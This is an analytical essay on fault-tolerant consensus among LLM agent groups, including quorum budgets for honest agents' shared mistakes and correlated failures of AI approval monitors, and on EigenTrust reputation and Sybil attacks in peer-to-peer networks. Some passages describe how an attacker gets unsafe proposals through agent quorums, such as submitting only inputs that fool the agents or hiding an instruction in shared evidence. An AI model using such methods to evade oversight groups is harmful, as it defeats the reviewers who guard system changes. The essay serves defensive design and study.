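SAC's own before-and-after figures are more informative, and they show that it mostly preserves accuracy and seldom raises it much. The clearest gain came on MATH-500. On a different sample of mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model, individual accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.0 points. With GPT-5 on commonsense questions, it stayed level or fell by up to 2.8 points. On HMMT-25, all four honest agents had the right answer to every problem before they exchanged anything. A majority vote on their first answers would have scored 100%, so the exchange lowered the group's score by almost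 seven points.

The answers also did not settle the way numbers do under a trimming protocol. In the fully linked commonsense run with GPT-5, the strong agents began at 83.3% and then scored 66.7%, 80.0%, 73.3%, 76.7%, 70.0% and 83.3% after successive rounds. Over the first three rounds, the weak agents' scores moved in the opposite direction, which suggests the two groups may have been partly trading answers. If an operator had stopped after three rounds to save calls, the strong agents would have finished 10 percentage points below where they started.

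### Why three out of seven does not break the one-third bound

The one-third bound allows two Byzantine members in a group of seven, and SAC sets F to 3. In most of the comparisons, however, only one agent was Byzantine, and the other two counted toward F were weak agents that followed the protocol.

Some runs did include three Byzantine agents, and SAC still did well. On 30 mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini in the fully linked network, the honest majority was right on 93.3% with SAC and 60.0% with CP-WBFT. But the Byzantine agents sent the same answer to all their neighbors, and even classical trimming can tolerate up to three such agents in a fully linked group of seven.

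SAC also does not provide agreement, the property that the bound concerns. After six rounds on MATH-500 in the fully linked network, the strong agents were right on 72% of problems and the weak ones on 55%. Agents that hold the same answer are either all right or all wrong, so the honest agents must still have disagreed on at least 17% of the problems. If the group has to act on one answer, it needs a further step to choose it. If the agents choose by exchanging unsigned votes, a Byzantine agent can send different votes to different agents, and the one-third bound applies again.

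### DecentLLMs

Jo and Park designed DecentLLMs to return a single answer. Worker agents answer the question without seeing one another's work. Separate evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, including factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators share their scores through a broadcast protocol that stops a Byzantine evaluator from giving different scores to different peers. The honest evaluators therefore hold the same scores, apply the same formula and choose the same answer. This gets round PBFT's requirement for deterministic replicas, because the models' varying judgements become fixed inputs to a deterministic calculation.

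The formula is the geometric median. If A_k is the list of five scores that evaluator k gave to an answer, the combined score is the point z with the smallest total distance to all the lists:

minimise Σ ‖z − A_k‖, summed over the evaluators k

An extreme score drags an average towards it in proportion to its distance, but it has much less effect on this point.

DecentLLMs needs an honest majority among the workers and another among the evaluators. This is consistent with the classical results, because Jo and Park assume signed messages and a known limit on delays, and under those conditions 2f + 1 members are enough to combine their values.

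One experiment tested how many Byzantine evaluators the system could tolerate by adding them to eight honest ones, which ran Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models. The Byzantine evaluators gave full marks to a Byzantine worker and zero to every other worker. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators. With seven, it chose the Byzantine worker's answer, although the honest evaluators still had a majority. An honest majority keeps the geometric median within some distance of the honest scores, but that distance can grow large as the Byzantine share approaches half.

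Jo and Park's published scores also imply that plain averaging would have tolerated five Byzantine evaluators, only one fewer than the geometric median. The eight honest evaluators gave the winning answer 710 points in total and the Byzantine worker's answer 181, and each Byzantine evaluator could add at most 100 points to its favourite. Robust formulas matter more when scores have no ceiling. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that one corrupted judge can then push an average arbitrarily far, and they propose a robust estimate that tolerates corruption of up to half the panel. With 30% corruption, their panel of three models with 38 billion parameters in total did better than the best single judge, which had 675 billion.

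On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for voting that needs two-thirds of the group and 50 for majority voting. They estimated the voting scores without running the protocols, by assuming that a leader would propose a mediocre answer and that it would pass because enough agents had worse ones. With nine workers, this means comparing the top-ranked answer with the fourth- and fifth-ranked ones, so the result shows mainly that the evaluators' ranking was somewhat informative. The evaluators were also more capable models than the workers, and Jo and Park did not test how many of the questions the evaluators could answer on their own.

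Doing without a leader more clearly improves speed. In Jo and Park's simulations, DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds no matter how many agents were Byzantine. The leader-based protocols slowed down with each additional Byzantine agent, because in the worst case each one takes a turn as leader and wastes it.

### Weighted voting behind a leader

*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps the leader and the two-thirds threshold but gives the agents unequal votes. The leader sends out its answer, and each follower approves that answer unless it judges its own to be better. The answer passes when the approving agents hold more than two-thirds of the total weight. An agent's weight combines the quality of its past answers with a trust value for its conduct.

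Their safety proof assumes n = 3f + 1 agents and treats f Byzantine agents as holding at most f/n of the weight. That holds for equal votes, but the design is meant to weight votes unequally. In a group of ten, a single Byzantine agent with 40% of the weight could block every decision. The proof should instead assume a limit on the Byzantine agents' share of the weight, which an operator can only ensure if the weights reflect how honest the agents are. The leader also assigns the weights, so a dishonest leader can favour its accomplices.

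The experiments do not show whether weights would track honesty, because Luo and colleagues drew the trust values from a chosen statistical distribution and left measuring them to other work. Fifteen volunteers rated the weighted network's answers 20.5% higher in quality than a single model's and 8.8% higher than those of a network that lacked the voting protocol and was open to malicious models. These ratings measure satisfaction, which may differ from how often the answers were right.

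### Scores and right answers

The counting argument behind trimming still works for SAC, but it applies to scores. Suppose a Byzantine answer survives step 4 even though the agent scored it below its own answer. The agent must have dropped F other neighbours whose answers scored no higher. At most F − 1 of those neighbours can be Byzantine, so at least one was honest. Every surviving answer therefore scores at least as high as the agent's own answer or that of some honest neighbour.

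With thermometers, the equivalent result is useful because a value between honest readings is close to them. A high score, however, indicates a right answer only if the scorer can recognise one. An agent that scores a persuasive wrong answer 0.8 and a correct one 0.6 will move towards the wrong answer even if it follows the protocol perfectly. Classical trimming cuts both ends of the list because a liar may report a value that is too high or too low, but SAC cuts only the bottom. A liar that writes a convincing answer therefore ends up at the top of the list, which the model is prompted to look at first.

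Neither SAC nor DecentLLMs faced such a liar in these tests. SAC's Byzantine agents repeated a stored answer that the weak model had given to a different kind of query. The published averages imply that the Byzantine agent had the right answer about 35% of the time on MATH-500. Jo and Park's Byzantine workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, and Jo and Park say that these answers showed clear signs of malicious content. Rejecting such answers required much less judgement than finding the flaw in a plausible argument.

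Even without persuasive liars, honest evaluators made serious mistakes. In the example that Jo and Park print in full, five of the ten workers answered correctly. The evaluators ranked three of those answers highest, but they ranked a wrong answer fourth, with a combined score of 83.0. The other two correct answers ranked below it, one with only 55.6. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the wrong answer 100, its highest mark for any worker. Adding evaluators would not help if they tend to make the same mistakes.

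How well a scorer does probably depends on the task. On MATH-500, SAC raised the weak agents from 42% to 55% in the fully linked network, so they apparently recognised some correct answers they had not found themselves, although part of the gain may have come from trying again. On the commonsense tests, the same weak model stayed at 50%. This fits the idea that a solution to a mathematics problem is often easier to check than to find, while a model that lacks a piece of everyday knowledge has little to check an answer against. The SAC researchers acknowledge that an overconfident agent may also score its neighbours' correct answers low, discard them and stay wrong.

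If the scores came from an external check, such as running a submitted program against a good set of tests, a high score would mean that the answer was correct. But an agent that can run the tests can accept the first program that passes, whoever sent it, so it needs only one neighbour with a working program, however many of the others are Byzantine.

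## The view that agreement among honest agents does not establish truth

Trimming and scoring can protect a group from a minority of Byzantine agents, but only if the honest agents judge answers well. He and Yu consider cases where honest agents make the same misjudgment. In their service account example, a group with no Byzantine members grants write access that it should have refused.

They call it the honest quorum problem when a group's honest agents can supply a quorum for an invalid proposal without help from Byzantine agents.

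A test for external validity would prevent this if every agent could calculate the result, as it can when checking whether an account is overdrawn. But whether a service account should have write access depends on context that nobody has reduced to a calculation, so the agents have to estimate the answer. A proposal that satisfies the operator's rules may still be unsafe if those rules leave out something that safety requires.

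### Coherent and scattered faults

Epistemic faults include approving an invalid proposal, rejecting a valid one, and abstaining when the group needs a vote. The harm depends on whether several agents make the same mistake. Faults are coherent when honest agents converge on the same invalid proposal, which may then reach a quorum. They are scattered, or "dispersive" in He and Yu's term, when no invalid proposal gathers enough support to pass. For example, one agent might reject a valid request, another might time out, and a third might word its answer so differently that the software does not count it with the others. Scattered faults can still block a valid proposal.

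He and Yu give each danger its own budget:

- **e** is a cap on the number of honest agents that approve any one invalid proposal.
- **u** is a cap on the number of honest agents whose support for a valid proposal is unusable, whatever the reason.

Both caps hold with high probability rather than with certainty. If F is the number of honest agents that approve an invalid proposal, and δ is the risk the operator will accept, then e is the smallest number for which

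P(F > e) ≤ δ

u is defined in the same way, with its own accepted risk. If both risks are 5%, the probability that both caps hold is at least 90%, whether or not their failures are independent. Byzantine agents count towards f, not towards either budget.

### Choosing a quorum

An invalid proposal can win the votes of all f Byzantine agents and up to e honest ones. To keep it from passing, the quorum must be larger than that total:

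q > f + e

Two conflicting proposals must not both pass either. The overlap argument behind the one-third bound supplies this condition unchanged:

2q − n > f

The budget e does not appear here, because a mistaken honest agent still votes only once. Finally, a valid proposal must be able to pass even if the Byzantine agents withhold their votes and u honest agents provide no usable support:

q ≤ n − f − u

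Putting the largest permitted q into the other two conditions shows how many agents the group needs:

n > 2f + e + u

n > 3f + 2u

If honest agents make no mistakes, e and u are both zero and the stricter condition is n > 3f, the classical bound.

In a group of seven with f = 1, u = 1 and e = 2, validity requires at least four votes, agreement requires at least five, and liveness allows no more than five. The quorum must therefore be five, which would still work if e were 3. If e is 4, validity requires six votes, but only five are sure to be available, so no quorum works. Adding an eighth agent ensures a sixth vote, which solves the problem as long as e stays at 4. If the new agent is a copy of a model that already makes the mistake, e may rise to 5, and then no quorum works for the group of eight either.

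A more cautious designer could treat every mistaken agent as Byzantine and apply the one-third bound to the total. That requires n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, or ten agents when f = 1 and e = 2. With separate limits for Byzantine and mistaken agents, and u = 1, six agents are enough, using a quorum of four. Fewer are needed because honest agents may approve something invalid, but they do not send different votes to different peers.

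Under these formulas, unusable support can also increase the required group size more than false approval does. As long as e is no more than f + u, false approvals add nothing to the required size, because the quorum already needed for agreement is large enough to block them. Beyond that point, each false approval requires one more agent. Each unit of u requires two more agents whenever agreement is the condition that sets the group size, because it lowers the largest usable quorum and so shrinks the overlap between quorums. An operator who makes agents more suspicious to reduce e may therefore need a larger group.

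### Why counting votes cannot guarantee truth

These conditions are useful only if the operator has reason to believe that e is small. Any voting rule needs some assumption of this sort, as He and Yu prove. Their proof, like the one about the three generals, compares two situations that look the same.

Any rule that sometimes approves proposals, and decides only from the votes, the voters' identities and any fixed weights attached to them, can approve an invalid proposal. The votes it accepts could come from agents that correctly approved a valid proposal, but the same agents could also cast exactly the same votes for an invalid one because they all made the same mistake. The rule cannot distinguish the two cases, so it approves in both. If nothing limits how honest agents err, this shared mistake could occur every time. Raising the threshold does not change this, because even a unanimous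 vote can be wrong.

A related proof concerns clones, meaning agents that run the same model in the same way. Suppose that a hidden weakness, when triggered, makes every clone approve the same invalid proposal, and that there are enough clones to form a quorum. The group's chance of failure is then at least the chance that the weakness is triggered. Adding clones can average out random errors, but it cannot reduce the risk below that level.

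Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive a similar floor from a model that reliability engineers use for backup parts with shared weaknesses. Let γ be the probability that a shared weakness makes every reviewer miss a fault, and let r be the probability that a reviewer misses it independently when the shared weakness plays no part. The probability that k reviewers all miss the fault is

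γ + (1 − γ)rᵏ

If γ is 2% and r is 10%, a single reviewer misses 11.8% of faults, two together miss 3.0% and three miss 2.1%. Adding more reviewers never brings the rate below 2%, even though the model counts a fault as caught if any one reviewer objects. If two reviewers each missed 11.8% of faults but their errors were independent, both would miss only 1.4%. That is a best case, because reviewers with no shared components can still miss the same hard cases, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out.

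He and Yu conclude that a guarantee of validity needs support from outside the vote. They list four kinds: a program that decides whether a proposal is valid, a trusted verifier, independent evidence of validity, or a justified limit on how many honest agents approve wrongly. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a simple case of the first kind. GPT-4 proposes plans for a robot that rearranges blocks, and a program checks whether each plan follows the rules and reaches the goal. The robot carries out only valid plans, however often GPT-4 proposes invalid ones. The program checks only the requirements written into it. The budget e is support of the fourth kind, and someone has to justify it by comparing the agents' votes with known correct answers.

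The proofs rule out an unconditional guarantee, but agreement is good evidence when different models mostly make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among different models was better than any other practical method tested for choosing among 12 solutions written by one strong model. This held on every benchmark that still left room for improvement. However, shared errors set a limit on accuracy, which the researchers could predict closely from measurements of the models.

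Results are worse when models share misconceptions. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, polled five models 25 times each on questions of fact, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasting. No voting rule was consistently more accurate than a single answer. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which used groups of agents to look for software defects, documents three cases where every agent agreed on a wrong finding. An operator cannot tell from the proofs which of these situations a group is in, because that depends on how its members' errors are distributed.

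### Shared evidence

Agents that run different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same faulty source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a proposal to delete a copy of a database. The copy is still handling three queries, but a monitoring service wrongly reports none. If three agents all rely on that service, each has good reason to approve the deletion. If only one relies on it, while another reads network traffic and the third reads the database's own status, two of the three have evidence that the copy is in use. They will outvote the first if they act on that evidence.

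The paper uses the term epistemic fault domain for all the agents that a single upstream fault can reach. The cut is the smallest number of upstream faults that could together reach enough agents to approve a proposal. If approval takes three votes out of five and one outdated data feed reaches three agents, the cut is one. The cut is at least two if approval takes four votes and no fault reaches more than two agents.

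Adding agents while keeping the same threshold cannot raise the cut, because the agents that could already approve the proposal still can. In the example with the outdated feed, two hundred more agents with perfect sources would not help if three votes were still enough. The operator has to give the existing agents separate sources or require more votes.

The cut depends on how thoroughly someone has traced the sources. Two agents that query different services seem separate, but if both services turn out to draw on one database, the cut for a unanimous pair falls from two to one. He and Yu therefore recommend treating sources of unknown origin as shared. The common origin can also be a model's own earlier work. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a model that writes a procedure, infers its purpose, makes up examples and judges the results. If the model has misunderstood the goal, all its favourable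 assessments may repeat that error.

A high cut does not measure how likely an unsafe approval is, because separate sources may all be unreliable and agents with sound sources may still reason badly. He and Yu compared the effects of different sources and different models in a simulation where two votes out of three were enough for approval and one source was corrupted.

| Simulated group | Unsafe proposals approved |
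|---|---|
| Same model, shared source | 97.3% |
| Different models, shared source | 96.8% |
| Same model, separate sources | 6.7% |
| Different models, separate sources | 6.7% |

In the simulation results in the table, separate sources appear to matter far more than different models. The simulated agents were random draws with error rates chosen by He and Yu, and this comparison left out faults that affect a whole model family. It therefore confirms that the program matches the theory but is not evidence of how real models behave. He and Yu also designed a benchmark of 120 tasks for real models but did not report running any models on it. Stronger support for the importance of separate sources comes from *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), which tested real models on payment approval. The attacks that reliably won approval for fraud worked through a source of evidence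 and fooled only the models that read that source.

### A test with real models

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, did test groups of real models, but did not name them. They wrote 500 scenarios in which an agent proposes a change to a computer system, such as clearing files from a backup volume that holds the only usable copy of a database. They used 100 scenarios to set the agents' weights and other parameters, and the other 400 for testing. The main results exclude ambiguous scenarios, which leaves 120 unsafe and 250 safe proposals, each tried five times.

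| Method | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Group of agents running the same model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Diverse group | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The diverse group approved about two unsafe proposals in 600 trials. The group whose agents all ran the same model did no better than one agent. We would expect this from the clone argument if the agents shared most of their mistakes.

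The contrast overstates the effect of diversity alone. The single-model group ran only a compact model, while the diverse group could also use two frontier models. The diverse group's other advantages included specialised roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and the power of some roles to veto a proposal. When He and Yu replaced the specialised roles with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8%. Removing the diversity requirement raised them to 6.9%, and removing the vetoes raised them to 3.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from telling each agent what to look for.

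They also resampled the test results to imitate different levels of correlation between the agents' failures. The diverse group's rate of unsafe approval was 0.1% with no correlation, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% when failures were fully correlated. Most of the increase came above 0.5, so a group that looks safe at moderate correlation could become much less safe if its members' errors became more correlated.

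These results do not include either budget. The approval rate is how often the whole group went wrong, but estimating e requires knowing how many honest agents approved each unsafe proposal. The groups also varied in size and weighted their votes. In 164 of the 400 test scenarios, the group had only two agents, too few to tolerate a single Byzantine member under the conditions derived above.

### Whether an operator can know the budgets

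None of the three papers by He and Yu measures e or u on real models. The values e = 2 and u = 1 come from an invented example in the paper on honest quorums, where they describe a group of seven drawn from three model families. The example assigns e = 5 and u = 2 to seven copies of one model, and no quorum works for those values. The mixed group's advantage is therefore an assumption of the example.

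He and Yu explain how an operator could estimate the budgets. The operator gives the agents proposals already known to be invalid, counts how many honest agents approve each one, and chooses a cap that the count rarely exceeds, with a margin for sampling error. The operator estimates u in the same way, using proposals known to be valid.

An operator needs a great many test cases to show that a cap fails very rarely. If the agents never exceed the cap on 500 randomly chosen invalid proposals, the operator can be 95% confident that they would exceed it on fewer than about 0.6% of such proposals. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the operator would need about three million such proposals with no failures.

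The rate at which pairs of agents err together does not determine how often all of them err together. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. If all three err independently, they are all wrong in one case out of eight. If the number of wrong agents is always one or three, with the four possible combinations equally likely, the individual and pairwise error rates are the same, but all three are wrong in one case out of four. If the number is always zero or two, again with the four combinations equally likely, those rates are still the same, but all three are never wrong together.

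Summaries of correlation have the same limitation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that unanimous agreement among ten model judges provided only as much evidence as agreement among about 3.5 independent ones. That is a reason not to treat the ten judgments as independent, but it does not measure how often seven or eight of the judges would approve the same invalid proposal.

*Pramana* (2026) describes a regress in which measuring a model judge requires correct answers, and improving those answers may require a better judge, which must also be measured. He and Yu avoid this by limiting calibration to cases with well-supported answers, such as those that a policy-checking program can decide. In their test with real models, for example, a program labeled the scenarios and two authors checked the labels. But an operator who can run such a program on live proposals has little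 need for a vote. The budgets are therefore easiest to measure where they are least useful, and they are more useful when the right answer is available only later or at great expense. An operator might, for example, use the results of past audits to set a quorum for decisions that cannot wait for an audit.

Even a good estimate goes out of date, so He and Yu suggest that it should normally expire after 30 days, and immediately if anyone changes a model, a tool or a document collection that the agents search. Companies that provide models may update them without notice, so the operator also needs to run test cases regularly to detect changes in behaviour. When an estimate expires, the system should use a more conservative threshold or refer decisions to a person until someone has recalibrated the group.

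The problem is more serious when an adversary chooses the proposals. He and Yu define e for a whole class of tasks by the worst invalid proposal in the class, but their calibration procedure counts how many agents approve a typical sample, so it can support only an average. Suppose that in the group of seven, with a quorum of five and one Byzantine agent, 5% of invalid proposals win four honest votes. The Byzantine agent can supply the fifth. If invalid proposals arrive at random, the group blocks 95% of them, but an attacker who knows which ones fool the agents can submit only those and succeed every time. Even an attacker who submits invalid proposals at random has a better than even chance of getting one through within 14 attempts.

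He and Yu acknowledge that an average is not enough against such an attacker. They propose either a cap that holds for everything the attacker could submit, or a larger f that includes any honest agents the attacker can influence. A sample of ordinary proposals cannot establish such a cap, and a larger f works only while the attacker's influence is limited. If the attacker can use one instruction hidden in the evidence to persuade every agent to approve, no choice of quorum will stop the proposal.

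## How EigenTrust scores peers in a file-sharing network

He and Yu's quorum rules need an operator who chooses the agents, tests them and estimates how many will fail. The file-sharing networks of the early 2000s had no such operator. On Gnutella, anyone could join under an invented name, search strangers' computers for a song or a program, and download it directly from one of them. Some attackers used this to spread viruses. Many more spread decoys, answering almost any search with a file that was damaged or did not work.

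*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed scoring the peers, the computers in the network, instead of checking the files. An attacker can produce any number of fake files, so blocking them one by one achieves little. The auction site eBay already scored its users by adding up the ratings that buyers and sellers had given each other over six months, but a central computer did the adding. EigenTrust was designed to let the peers compute the scores themselves and to prevent attackers from raising their scores by rating one another highly.

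### From downloads to scores

Each peer i counts its satisfactory and unsatisfactory downloads from every other peer j, and takes the difference:

s_ij = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j)

Suppose peer A has downloaded ten files from peer B, nine real and one fake, and two real files from peer C. A's count of real files minus fake ones is 8 for B and 2 for C.

If peers reported these counts directly, a liar could claim a million good downloads from an accomplice. Each peer therefore replaces its negative counts with zero and divides the rest by their total:

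c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ max(s_ik, 0), summed over all peers k

A's ratings are then 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C. Every peer now has the same amount of trust to give out, whatever it claims to have downloaded. But the ratings no longer distinguish a peer that has sent A nothing but fakes from one that A has never dealt with, because both get zero.

A has met only a few peers, so it asks the ones it trusts about the others and weights their opinions by its own ratings of them. Suppose B rates A at 0.9 and C at 0.1, while C rates A and B at 0.5 each. A's friends then give it a second opinion of C worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, well below A's own rating of 0.2. A can go on to ask its friends' friends, and so on. In a well-connected network, the answers eventually stop depending on who is asking, and every peer arrives at the same list of scores. The list t satisfies

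t = Cᵀt

where C here stands for the whole table of ratings, and Cᵀ is that table with its rows and columns swapped. In words, a peer's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the score of the peer that gave it. For the three peers this means

t_A = 0.9 t_B + 0.5 t_C

t_B = 0.8 t_A + 0.5 t_C

t_C = 0.2 t_A + 0.1 t_B

The scores must also add up to 1, which gives about 0.45 for A, 0.42 for B and 0.13 for C. A computer finds them by starting with equal scores and applying the three formulas repeatedly. The first round gives 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, the second gives 0.44, 0.42 and 0.14, and the third gives scores correct to two decimal places. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

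Kamvar and colleagues also describe the scores as the result of a random walk. A hypothetical visitor moves from peer to peer, choosing each next peer with a probability equal to the current peer's rating of it. A peer's score is the share of time the visitor spends there. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages on the same principle.

### Why some peers must be trusted in advance

Two more peers, D and E, now join the network. They rate only each other, and no honest peer has ever downloaded anything from them. If all five peers start with equal scores, D and E keep passing their two-fifths of the trust back and forth, and the others share the remaining three-fifths in the same proportions as before. A ends up with 0.27, B with 0.25, C with 0.08, and D and E with 0.20 each, so D and E outrank C just by rating each other highly. Different starting scores would give a different result,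 so the network has no single correct list of scores. *Extending Eigentrust with the Max-Plus Algebra* (Afanador, Oren and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example in which one peer is cut off from two others.

One good rating from an honest peer makes this worse. Suppose C downloads a real file from D and then rates D at 0.1, and A and B at 0.45 each. Some of C's trust flows to D in every round and none comes back from D or E, so D and E eventually hold all the trust.

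Kamvar and colleagues prevent this by sending part of the trust back to a few pre-trusted peers in every round:

t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − a)Cᵀt⁽ᵏ⁾ + ap

Here k is the round number, p is a list that divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose A is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.1. If nobody else rates D and E, they lose a tenth of their trust each round and get none back, so their scores fall to zero. A, B and C end up with 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12. If C has given D that one rating of 0.1, D and E end up with about 0.05 each, rather than all of the trust.

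The calculation also starts from the pre-trusted peers, and a peer that has rated nobody is treated as trusting them. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, because the method works less well if even one belongs to the attackers. Somebody has to make this choice before the algorithm has any evidence. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) say in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that EigenTrust is not fully distributed because it depends on these peers.

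### Who computes the scores and how peers use them

Several other peers, called score managers, compute each peer's score, because a peer that computed its own could lie about it. A hash function, which turns the peer's name into an unpredictable position in the network, determines which peers are its managers. Anyone who wants the score asks all the managers and takes the majority answer.

The vote fails if too many managers collude. Kamvar and colleagues say this becomes a danger when a single group controls more than 40% of the network. If each peer has three randomly chosen managers, a group controlling 40% of the network would have a majority among the managers of about 35% of peers.

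When several peers offer a file, EigenTrust has the downloader choose one at random, with probabilities in proportion to their scores. Kamvar and colleagues also tried always choosing the peer with the highest score. In that test, one of 20 honest peers was on its way to serving nearly every request it could answer, because each download raised its score further. With random choice, the busiest peer handled 8% of requests. EigenTrust also reserves a 10% chance for peers with a score of zero, since newcomers could not otherwise earn a score.

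### Simulated attacks

Most of the simulations had 60 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted peers and a varying number of attackers. The conditions favoured the attackers, who connected to the ten best-connected peers and answered far more searches than the pre-trusted peers. Honest peers sent a fake by mistake 5% of the time. A peer that received a fake tried other sources until it had the real file, so one search could lead to several fake downloads.

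| Attackers' strategy | Attackers' share of the network | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Send only fakes, and rate highly any attackers they happen to meet | 0–70% | About 10% of downloads are fake |
| Send only fakes, and give all their trust to known accomplices | 0–70% | With 40% attackers, about 10% of downloads are fake, against 87% without EigenTrust |
| Collude, but send some real files as camouflage | 27% | Fakes peak at 28% of downloads, when half the attackers' files are real |
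| Divide into spies, who send only real files, and accomplices, who send only fakes and receive all the spies' trust | 39% | About 5,000 fake downloads cost the attackers 400 real uploads |

Kamvar and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 10% to honest mistakes, although the chance reserved for peers with a score of zero probably contributed. The results for the largest groups of attackers are more doubtful because the simulations assumed that score managers always computed scores correctly. Colluding attackers could prevent this once they made up more than 40% of the network.

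Camouflage works because the count is the number of real files a peer sends minus the number of fakes. A peer that sends more real files than fakes keeps a positive count, and one that sends fewer eventually loses it. However, this strategy requires attackers to improve the network by uploading real files, and they must upload more than 1,000 of them to get 5,000 fakes downloaded. Spies take less effort and are harder to expose. They never send fakes, so downloaders have no reason to mark them down, and they do their damage through the ratings they give.

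Kamvar and colleagues also describe an attack that EigenTrust does not address, in which a peer sends a virus once in every hundred requests and the real file otherwise. Its count rises by 99 − 1 = 98 per hundred downloads, while an honest peer that makes mistakes 5% of the time gains only 95 − 5 = 90, so the attacker looks more trustworthy. They considered this a minor problem at the time because people used these networks mostly for music and video and seldom for programs.

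### Sybil attacks

The simulations gave each attacker one identity, but an attacker on an open network can freely create many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how a computer could check that two names belong to two different machines. Without a central authority, it can only set them a task that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same short time. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of members. If new members are accepted once q existing members vouch for them, an attacker with q accepted identities can bring in an unlimited number of others.

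Any rule that counts members has this weakness, including the one-third bound. Ten honest machines and one attacker with five identities make a group of 15 with five Byzantine members. Tolerating five Byzantine members requires a group of at least 16.

EigenTrust is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one attacker creates many identities. The attacker can fill the pool of zero-score peers with them and send one fake file from each identity before discarding that identity. This also crowds out honest newcomers, who almost never get the chance to prove themselves. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new identity harder to create, for example by asking the user to read distorted text in a picture, though software can now do this too.

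An attacker can also use Sybils to raise its own score. Suppose that in the five-peer example E is an identity that D has invented. C's single rating alone would give D a score of about 0.01, but D scores 0.05 because E returns all the trust it receives. In the random walk, a visitor who reaches D now moves back and forth between D and E until the formula sends it to a pre-trusted peer. In simulations of an online market, Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, found that one Sybil measurably raised an attacker's EigenTrust score and that 50 Sybils more than doubled it. Sybils created by a pre-trusted peer had on average nine times the score of those created by others, which makes corrupting such a peer especially worthwhile.

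Better formulas can solve only part of the problem. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybils. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on which peer is which. An attacker can create a Sybil for every peer in the network and have the Sybils rate one another exactly as the real peers do. The copy has the same pattern as the original, so the Sybil that imitates the most trusted peer gets the same score as that peer.

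Traupman treats EigenTrust as symmetric because everyone uses the same pre-trusted peers. Strictly speaking, it is asymmetric, because copies of those peers would get no special share of trust and the copied network would end up with no trust. The attack by D and E works either way, so breaking the symmetry is not enough to make a system safe.

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which asymmetric functions resist Sybils. One example is maximum flow, in which each peer computes its own scores for the others. It treats every rating as a pipe of limited width, and a peer's score is the most trust that could flow to it from the peer computing the score. If the honest peers' ratings of an attacker add up to 5, and its Sybils have no other links to honest peers, no Sybil can score more than 5, however highly they rate one another. But every Sybil can score 5 and ask for service in its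 own name, so, as Stannat and colleagues point out, the Sybils can still gain without limit as a group.

### Fresh starts and late betrayals

A peer with a bad record can also drop its name and return as a newcomer, which is called whitewashing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) models this as a game in which strangers meet in pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each and two cheaters get nothing, while a cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If players must keep their names and expect to stay for at least two rounds, they can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheater can escape this punishment. Veterans can make that unprofitable by treating every newcomer badly for a while, so that a player loses more by taking a new name than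 it gains by cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than this one.

EigenTrust follows the same principle by starting newcomers at zero, but a peer with a bad record still gains by taking a new name. A peer that has sent someone 60 fake files and ten real ones has a count of −50 with that person, which EigenTrust treats as zero. It would have to send 51 more real files under its old name before that person's rating of it rose above zero, but only one under a new name.

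Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives to distrusting newcomers. An entry fee lets members trust newcomers, but it keeps out people who would gain little from joining. An authority could instead issue each person one permanent pseudonym per network without revealing who is behind it. That would stop whitewashing and most Sybils, but it would require a central authority, which these networks were designed to avoid.

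Other attackers keep the same name and build up trust before they cheat. A peer with 1,000 good uploads to one user can send that user 999 fakes before its count reaches zero. The count also ignores what each file was worth, so a peer can build up trust with songs that nobody would bother to fake, then send a fake when someone wants an expensive program.

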